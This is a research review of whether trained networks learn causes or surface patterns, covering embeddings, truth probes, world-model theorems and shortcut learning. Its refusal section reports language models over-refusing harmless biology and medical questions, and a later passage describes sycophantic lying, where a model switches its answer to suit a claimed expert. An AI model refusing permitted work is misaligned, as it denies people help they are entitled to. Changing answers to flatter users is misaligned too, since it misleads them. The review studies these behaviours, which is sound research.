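*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of more than 40 language models with human categories from three 1970s psychology studies, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds, furniture and clothing. Shani and colleagues sorted each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

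Agreement reached about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, even older methods that learn embeddings by tracking which words occur near one another, also came close to the modern models. This much agreement therefore requires little more than data on which words occur together.

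The models did worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category people consider an item to be. For example, people consider robins more typical birds than penguins. Shani and colleagues compared people's ratings with how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though it reached 0.38 for BERT.

They treat this as a failure to capture meaning, but it isn't necessarily a failure for causal kinds, because a penguin is descended from the first birds just as much as a robin is. The raw distances also may not reflect all the information the models have. This was true of the image networks, whose match with human similarity ratings improved after reweighting.

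Shani and colleagues also scored how compactly each set of groups summarises the items. If $e_i$ is the embedding of item $i$ and $\bar e_c$ is the centre of group $c$, the score for $n$ items is

$$L = I(X;C)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. The second is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group. Lower scores mean a more compact summary. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards compression, while human concepts keep details that help with flexible reasoning.

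The method makes this result hard to avoid, as the toy network from earlier shows. It places the dolphin at (9, 3), the shark at (9, 0), the cow at (1, 3) and the ray at (4, 0). The first term is 1 bit for any division into two pairs. Pairing the dolphin with the shark and the cow with the ray gives an average squared distance of 3.4, for a score of 4.4. Separating mammals from fish gives 11.1, for a score of 12.1. The biological grouping looks inefficient only because this embedding gives so much weight to shape. Shani and colleagues used k-means, a clustering method that chooses groups to make this squared distance small, while the people who supplied the human categories were not trying to fit any model's embedding.

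### Altered raccoons and apparent causes

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) includes language models' answers to cases from Keil's transformation studies. According to one answer, a raccoon that doctors have made to look and smell like a skunk is still a raccoon because its genes have not changed. According to another, it is "both a skunk and a raccoon". In a third answer, a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder is now a bird feeder. The first and third answers match those of the older children in Keil's studies.

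These answers show that a model can state the principle, but psychology textbooks discuss the raccoon example at length. A better test would use an animal and an operation that do not appear in the model's training data, with questions about the animal's offspring or organs instead of its name.

Wording can also suggest a cause where there is none. "The box was so heavy that it broke the shelf" describes a cause. "I was so sure that the shelf would hold" has similar wording, but being sure does not cause the shelf to hold. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) asked models whether sentences like these describe a causal relationship. Every model was right less than 20% of the time on the sentences about certainty. Llama 2 labeled more than 90% of sentences causal, whatever their type.

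The models' embeddings nevertheless contained some information about the difference. Probes separated causal sentences from those about certainty more clearly than they separated certainty from emotion, especially in Llama 2. But a probe could do this just by detecting adjectives such as "sure".

### Alarming words and actual harm

*XSTest* (2023) tests whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill time at an airport. It has 250 such questions and 200 that are unsafe. Its scoring separates full refusals from partial ones, such as an answer that warns against killing time and then suggests ways to do it.

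Six leading models scored from 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1 on this test, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), and Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated. But developers have had years to train on similar questions, so newer tests are more informative.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on XSTest and FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look unsafe. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses requests about biological research, including a set written to be legitimate. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals of medical questions, including exam questions from MedQA.

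| Harmless prompts | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 0.4–2.8% |
| FalseReject | The same six models | 15.2–45.2% |
| Legitimate biology research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% |
| Legitimate biology research | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |
| Legitimate biology research | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–0.4% |
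| Medical exam questions | Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |

A high refusal rate can mean that a system confuses alarming topics with harm, or that it tells them apart but its developer has chosen to be cautious. To distinguish these, researchers need to compare refusals of harmless and hazardous requests. *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, the share of hazardous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a system that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though six other models refused more requests overall. GPT-5.5 refused a smaller share of borderline requests (51.9%) than of legitimate ones (57.9%), which caution alone would not produce.

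The refusal may not come from the language model, because companies also run classifiers, separate programs that can block a request or an answer. *RefusalBench* found that 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's service carried the same reason code, and attributes them more to the route by which users reach the model than to the model's weights. Anthropic writes that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", though fewer than those for Fable 5 did at launch. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, at least as good as the other models' overall scores, so its refusals are weak evidence about how well it understands medicine.

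Training a model to refuse can make it rely on resemblance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training small models on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Afterward, two of the models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20%. A weight change that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for others that the network processes similarly, so refusal spreads to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

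*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines which parts of a prompt lead a model to refuse. When a model is trained to refuse the question "How do I steal a car without the owner noticing?", the harmless words around "steal" are also paired with a refusal. The model may then refuse someone who asks how to decorate a car without the owner noticing. In the models' activations, harmless questions that they refused were closer to such leftover wording than harmless questions that they answered were.

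### Do truth probes follow truth or phrasing?

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a probe using a single direction in a language model's activations can separate true statements from false ones, even on topics it was not fitted to. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording could explain this. It trains a classifier on the words and short phrases in statements about cities, then tests it on negated statements about Spanish translations. The classifier was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 96% and 99% in two sizes of Llama 2.

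The probes failed on a different change of wording, when they were fitted to statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The probe of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 was right only 7% of the time, and the classifier based on wording was right 0% of the time. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" makes a true statement about two different numbers false, so a method that learned which number pairs went with "true" would get every answer wrong. The probe of the 70-billion-weight version scored 55%, about chance.

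Negation causes a similar reversal in some layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to each layer of Llama 3.1 8B using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form. But up to layer 10, they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers classified both forms well. The early layers mostly encode whether a sentence is negated, and the model computes whether it is true in later layers.

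Larger and newer models do better here. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes carried over to negated statements on none of the six topics tested in Llama 2 7B, but on all six in Llama 3.1 70B. But Poulis and colleagues found that probes transfer much less well when the model must count or do several steps of arithmetic to work out whether a statement is true.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead. Their probes transferred well among definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 (chance is 0.5) on what they call sycophantic lying. Here, a model answers a science question, then changes its answer when a user who claims expertise prefers a different one. Some of these changes may not be lies, because the user's claim may have changed which answer the model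 represents as true. If so, a probe that classifies the new answer as true is correct about the model.

A single probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them, including sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. However, such a probe can also succeed by adding up several narrow directions, and its training data included examples of each kind.

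Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the separation between true and false statements holds when the statements are written differently. They added typos, rearranged the statements into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes to the altered statements, so a poor score could not result from using a probe fitted to ordinary English. True and false statements became harder to separate, even for questions that the model usually answered correctly. For typos and odd word order, the separation weakened more as perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, increased.

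Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge relies on superficial resemblance to their training text. But typos can make a statement harder to understand, for people as well as models, so some of the loss may not reflect shallow knowledge. Translation did more damage than its perplexity would predict, while negation did almost none. The loss was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B and nearly absent for Gemma 3 4B.

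### Knowing a classification and using it

A model that extends a property from birds to bees may have classified bees as birds, or it may classify them correctly when asked but fail to use that knowledge in the inference. To separate these possibilities, *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) includes a category only if both models under test have answered 20 questions about it correctly, so any later mistakes are unlikely to come from ignorance of the category. It then gives an invented property to "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears", and asks whether "my bear" or a bear in a picture has it.

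Models can also group things internally without being able to name the groups. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how six models represent numbers. In all six, activations differed more between numbers with different digit counts, such as 99 and 100, than the distance between the numbers would explain. Only two could identify the distinction when asked. The number of digits is a surface feature, but a model could similarly have a causal grouping that it cannot report.

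When Poulis and colleagues told the model to judge whether each statement was correct, the model's truth directions shifted, and probes sometimes transferred better between factual tasks. A probe fitted while a model is judging truth may therefore work less well when the model is doing something else.

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions they found affect a model's answers. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. Pushing them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse, which suggests the model does not rely on that direction to answer.

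## When does learning to predict lead a model to underlying causes?

Learning to predict leads a model to underlying causes only when the data distinguish the true causes from rival explanations and no easier pattern predicts almost as well. However, there is a serious argument that prediction alone should be enough for a large model trained on varied data.

### The compression argument

The argument has three steps:

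1. Causes compress data, because a few causes can account for many observations.
2. Describing data briefly and predicting it well amount to the same thing.
3. Training searches for good predictions, so it should find the causes.

A planet's orbit illustrates the first step. Suppose an astronomer records 1,000 positions of a planet, each as two coordinates, and rounds every coordinate to one of 7,000 values. Each coordinate then takes about 12.8 bits, and the whole record takes about 25,500 bits. But the law of gravity fixes every later position once we know the planet's starting position and velocity (two numbers each) and the Sun's mass. Storing these five numbers at 40 bits each takes 200 bits, plus a short statement of the law.

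The second step comes from information theory. If a predictor gives probability $p$ to what happens next, two people who share the predictor can encode the event in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. An event predicted at 50% takes 1 bit, and one predicted at 99% takes 0.014 bits. A language model's loss is this quantity, so a lower loss means a shorter message.

The third step is the weak one. The loss doesn't include the size of the predictor, so a network big enough to store the whole table of positions could predict them perfectly without compressing anything. Even a network that does compress the data may learn a short description other than the true causes. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which sum up a planet's path in a few numbers, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

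### Are models converging on reality?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give three reasons why training might favour one good rule over a stored table or a rival rule. Few ways of representing data serve many tasks at once, so adding tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best option. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. They conclude that models of all kinds are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality".

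Among 78 image models, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike. More surprisingly, better language models were more similar to image models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from text alone and images alone. Huh and colleagues measured this similarity with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many matched. The highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with 1,024 pictures, but most of the neighbours still differed.

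They also prove that convergence happens in a simplified world, where every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. Some models learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the simplified world, the similarity between two embeddings in such a model comes to equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the corresponding events, plus a constant. Pictures and sentences correspond to the same events, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on sentences learn the same similarities.

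*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the one-to-one assumption makes the PMI identical in every kind of data from the start. But real observations lose information. A photograph of a dolphin, for example, doesn't reveal its DNA. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this limit and found that more detailed captions made the two kinds of model agree more.

A bigger problem for our question is that PMI measures only what occurs together. Wolves occur with snow in both photographs and stories, so an image model and a language model could learn exactly the same association between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that some of the reported agreement between models may come from spurious correlations.

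The amount of agreement depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the bias in raw similarity scores described earlier grows with the width and depth of the networks, and corrects for it by shuffling which picture goes with which caption. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure, compares the overall arrangement of the embeddings. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore agree more about which items are close together, but there is little sign that they agree more about the distances.

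*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) weakens even this result. The agreement between image and language models falls to almost nothing when the collection of pictures grows and the number of neighbours stays fixed. It holds steady only if the number of neighbours grows too, staying at 1% of the collection. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is about 1%, so it may have detected little more than shared broad categories.

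The paper also says that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce this broad kind of agreement. Two models can be alike because they independently arrived at the same description of the world or because they trained on much of the same data, and only the first would support the hypothesis.

### What observation cannot settle

More data of the same kind doesn't always help a model learn what causes what. Suppose that on 45% of days it rains and the lawn is wet, on 45% neither happens, on 5% it rains but the lawn stays dry, and on 5% the lawn is wet without rain. If rain wets lawns, we can start with the cause and say that it rains on half of days, and that the lawn is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of days without rain. But we can also start with the effect and say that the lawn is wet on half of days, and that it rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. Both descriptions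 give the same four percentages, so training a model only to predict these days doesn't favor the true description over the other.

Hidden causes are harder still. Imagine that a plant's height depends on light, $z_1$, and the colour of its leaves on soil, $z_2$. The two causes are independent and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Height is $2z_1$ and colour is $z_2$. Now define two other variables by rotating the first two through 45 degrees:

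$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Each of these has variance $(1+1)/2=1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussians, zero covariance means that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent too. They have exactly the same distribution as light and soil. Written in terms of them, the plant's traits are

$$\text{height}=\sqrt2\,(u_1-u_2),\qquad \text{colour}=\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}$$

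A rival botanist could claim that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the real causes, and that each affects both traits. Both theories predict a variance of 4 for height, a variance of 1 for colour, and no correlation, so measuring more plants wouldn't show which is right.

This example relies on a special property of Gaussians. If light and soil were spread evenly between two limits, their possible combinations would fill a square, and a simple rotation would be detectable because the square would be visibly tilted. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more complicated transformations can still go undetected. For any set of independent hidden causes with a smooth enough distribution, infinitely many other sets mix all the causes together and produce the same data.

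The theorem still allows a learner to succeed if it has correct assumptions built in. So Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to give each hidden cause its own number. The random starting weights and the settings mattered more to the results than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the successful networks without knowing the true causes.

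### What interventions, environments and time add

An intervention can settle causal questions that observation can't. If a gardener hoses the lawn and it rains no more often than usual, wet lawns don't cause rain. Similarly, if a lamp changes just one of the hidden causes in the plants, only one trait will change under the first theory, but both will under the second.

Data from different environments can sometimes substitute for an experiment. Suppose a second town has rain on only 20% of days, but rain affects lawns there in the same way. The lawn is still wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days, but the share of wet-lawn days with rain falls from 90% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Only the relation from cause to effect stays the same. This reasoning requires that the towns differ only in how often it rains. Some training methods build on it by looking for relations that hold in every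 environment.

Time order rules out some explanations, since effects don't come before their causes. But dark clouds make people pick up umbrellas before it rains, so umbrellas come before rain without causing it. Changes over time can also help identify hidden causes. Suppose light today has a correlation of 0.9 with light tomorrow, while soil today is uncorrelated with soil tomorrow. Then $u_1$ today has a correlation of −0.45 with $u_2$ tomorrow. A learner that assumes separate causes change independently over time could use this correlation to reject the rival theory, though not if light and soil were equally persistent.

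### Agents that cope with change

The strongest form of the compression argument requires more than good predictions under one set of conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model, meaning a diagram of which variables directly influence which, together with the probabilities involved. The decision can be as simple as labelling a photograph.

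Their proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a gambler bets each day on whether the lawn is wet, without seeing it, and always learns beforehand how anyone has interfered. First, someone prevents rain. The lawn is now wet 10% of the time, so the gambler bets on "dry". Next, someone also hoses the lawn with probability $q$. The chance of a wet lawn becomes $0.1(1-q)+q$, which passes 50% when $q$ is 44%, and the gambler switches to "wet". Anyone who sees the switch at 44% can work backwards to the original 10%. A similar test, in which someone makes it rain and then covers the lawn with probability $q$, reveals the 90% chance that the lawn is wet when it rains.

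Together the two numbers show that rain wets lawns. If wet lawns caused rain, the lawn would be wet half the time whether rain was forced or prevented, and the gambler would bet differently. The bets therefore contain information that daily records of rain and lawns lack.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the things that determine its payoff, just as betting doesn't wet the lawn.
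- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent does well after every intervention that sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. This includes interventions on variables that it can't see.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which some cause never affects the average payoff.

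The agent is also told which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so the theorem still applies to agents that succeed without being told. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, its causal model is approximately right and may miss weak influences.

No image classifier comes close to meeting the third condition. A network that recognises wolves on both snow and grass handles one kind of change. Richens and Everitt expect such partial robustness to require partial causal knowledge, but they don't prove it. They also stress that an agent that needs a causal model won't necessarily learn one. If the training data don't determine the direction of a causal influence, training on them won't produce a robust agent unless the learner starts with the right assumptions.

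Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents whose actions do change the world, and they vary the goals instead of the environment. Here a world model consists of the probabilities $P$ of moving from one state to another after each action. Let $n$ be the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then recover each $P$ from the agent's choices with an error of at most

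$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method again involves giving the agent a choice between two goals and recording which one it pursues. For a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals, it estimates a probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points, and with 5,001 subgoals, to within 1 point. In a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions, it recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely.

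The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a world model from such an agent's choices. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with only partial information.

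Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent that sees rain and wet lawns appear together can plan well for a new goal if it knows how often each combination of the two follows each of its actions. It needs to know which causes the other only when somebody interferes with the rain or the lawn.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the compression argument on planetary motion, the example its supporters favour. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. They represented each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, one week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. The transformer's predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation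 in planets' positions in new solar systems.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned about gravity. According to Newton, the force between a planet and the Sun is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions in each of five samples, which they called galaxies.

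| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

As a control, the researchers ran the same search on a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law every time.

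The program always returns a formula, and a strange one mostly indicates that no simple formula fits, so these formulas shouldn't be read as laws that the network had learned. The control was also easier than it looks, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit and can be inferred from positions only through the slight wobble that the planet gives the Sun. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, while the network received positions rounded to 0.014 of that distance. Still, a network that had to guess the masses could have learned how force depends on distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

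Learning about gravity would also have done little to improve the network's predictions in training. The simulated planets didn't pull on each other, so each one kept to its own ellipse.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of many games, then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. In other tests, the networks were more likely to treat two different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. The networks had been trained to predict the next move, and they had grouped positions partly by which moves could come next.

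### Newton with a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the network had no information that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. It never fully learned these spatial relations, which made a law about distance very hard to learn. The best linear readout from its embeddings accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates.

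They therefore trained new networks on simpler data, with one planet and ordinary numbers for coordinates. They also varied how many past positions the networks could use, and fitted probes for the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse. The table gives the share of variation the probes explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
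| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are all that Newton's method needs. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $\mathbf a$ the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2$$

A network given 100 positions can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse through them and continuing the curve, but a network given only two has to compute something like the acceleration $\mathbf a$.

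The result is a problem for the compression argument, because the networks with longer memories, which learned Kepler's description rather than Newton's, made better predictions on this task. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the noise they added to the positions during training. An ellipse fitted to a hundred noisy points is more reliable than a velocity calculated from two, so a longer memory might help less if the data were perfectly clean.

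The two kinds of network may also differ less than this contrast suggests. The Sun's pull was the same in every simulation, so a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and its ellipse. Each network had the information for both, and the probes show only which was easier to read out.

### What training learns first

Gradient training starts from small random weights and improves them step by step, rather than comparing all possible rules and choosing the best. The patterns a model learns early can therefore matter a great deal.

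*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out this order exactly for a simple network with two layers of weights and no non-linear functions. The network learns to list the properties of each item it receives. The paper's example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and this report uses the same items with a slightly longer list of properties.

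| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns. Each pattern gives every item a score and has a singular value $s$, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. We find $s^2$ by adding up the scores of the items that have a given property, squaring the sum, doing the same for every property, and dividing the total of these squares by the sum of the squared scores. The pattern that separates animals from plants has scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. "Moves" and "has roots" contribute 4 each, the last four properties contribute 1 each, and "grows" contributes nothing, so $s^2 = 12/4 = 3$. The pattern that separates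 the canary from the salmon has scores of 1, −1, 0 and 0, so its $s^2$ is 2/2 = 1.

Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. It is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, $s-a$. If the two weights are equal, this gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s-a)$$

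where $\tau$ sets the overall speed. While $a$ is tiny it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $s$, so the network learns strong patterns much sooner than weak ones. If $a$ starts at a small value $\epsilon$, learning the pattern almost completely takes a time of about $\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$. With a single layer of weights it takes $\tau\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$, which hardly depends on the strength of the pattern. The next table uses $\epsilon=0.001$ and gives times in units of $\tau$.

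| Pattern | $s$ | Time, two layers | Time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two-layer network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones, as children often do. When it can separate animals from plants but not yet the canary from the salmon, it gives both animals the average of their properties, so its output for "the salmon flies" is about 0.5. It later unlearns this mistake, which a one-layer network never makes.

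Saxe and colleagues then generated traits by a simplified form of evolution, in which each trait passes down a family tree and occasionally changes along a branch. The strongest patterns in the data matched the oldest splits in the tree, so a network trained on these data learns the tree from the oldest splits to the newest, even though the data don't include the tree itself.

But the network gives every trait the same weight, as a pheneticist would, and responds only to how many traits vary together. In this simulation that number is a good guide to descent, because traits changed at random and convergence was rare. If the items were instead a dolphin, a cow, a shark and a lizard, the data might contain eight contrasts between sea and land animals, such as fins against legs, and two between mammals and the rest. The singular values would then be 4 for habitat and 2 for ancestry, and the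 network would learn habitat in a little over half the time it takes to learn ancestry.

### Easy features and reliable ones

The network that Saxe and colleagues analysed eventually learns the weaker pattern, but a network with non-linear functions may keep relying on the easier one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

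Hermann and colleagues created data with two hidden features and mixed both into a list of 100 numbers. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was equally reliable or less so, but they made it more available by multiplying its values. The best possible classifier would weight each feature by its reliability, regardless of the size of its values. But when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time and its values were 64 times as large, the networks relied on it more than the best classifier would. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while networks without non-linear functions had almost none. The researchers also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that this kind of bias appears with a common non-linear function and disappears without it.

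One possible reason is that learning an easy feature reduces the pressure to learn another. With the usual loss for classifiers, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so an example it gets right with 99% confidence has only a fiftieth of the effect of one at 50%. If the network can already identify most of the wolves by the snow, few photographs will still change the weights enough for it to learn about the wolves' teeth.

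However, networks don't always learn shortcuts before the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tracked two shortcuts in a set of bird photographs, and the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. A measure of availability based on early learning can therefore miss a shortcut that matters later.

In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even though the square's colour predicted the label more reliably. They suggest that this may be why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal being classified.

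## Which data and kinds of input favour appearance, and which favour cause?

A feature that is easy to extract misleads a network only if it also predicts the labels in the training data. Suppose a network learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 10,000 photographs, all but 100 of which show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A network that uses only the background classifies 99% of the photographs correctly, so learning about the birds can raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the background conflicted with the bird in 3,000 of the photographs, learning about the birds could raise its accuracy by up to 30 points.

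### How often looks and kind come apart

The share of training examples that conflict with a shortcut matters because a learner can use them to avoid the shortcut, as *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) notes. In an experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, increasing how often a shortcut agreed with the true label made it easier for the network to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model, in which a common and strong shortcut dominates early training.

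A shortcut can come from how often each class appears in the data, not only from what is in the pictures. In one set of bird photographs, most of the birds were landbirds, and this imbalance became a second shortcut. A network that started from random weights began by giving the same answer for every photograph.

A weak shortcut can even help. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), some networks trained on slightly biased data did better on an unbiased test. The paper conjectures that the shortcut guides training towards a better solution, and that it becomes harmful when it outweighs the real features.

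Using a shortcut can also reduce a model's error under training conditions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures a model's reliance on the background by how closely its output follows the original label when only the background is kept from the original picture. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and error under training conditions, so a model that ignores the background may do worse on pictures like those it learned from.

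One remedy is to give the rare conflicting examples more weight in training. In the bird example, giving each of the 100 conflicting photographs 99 times the weight of the others would make the background useless as a guide. But *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that with this kind of weighting, larger networks did worse than smaller ones on the rare groups. A likely reason is that a large network can memorise the 100 photographs and use the background for the rest. Discarding most of the ordinary photographs worked much better for large networks. If only 100 ordinary photographs remain, the background is right just half the time, and a network that relies on it has to memorise the other half.

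### Variety can create a shortcut

Collecting data from more places can create a shortcut, even though it seems a natural way to weaken one. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from four collections, using nine diagnostic labels. They trained some networks on one hospital's X-rays and others on those plus a second hospital's, then tested all of them on patients from both hospitals. They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of its four accuracies for patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

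Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of X-rays fixed, the share rose to 51%.

The trouble comes from differences in how common a disease is. Fluid around the lungs appears in 40.3% of the X-rays in one collection, CheXpert, and in 6.0% of those in another, PadChest. Knowing only which collection an X-ray came from therefore changes the odds of disease by a factor of

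$$\frac{0.403/0.597}{0.060/0.940}\approx 10.6$$

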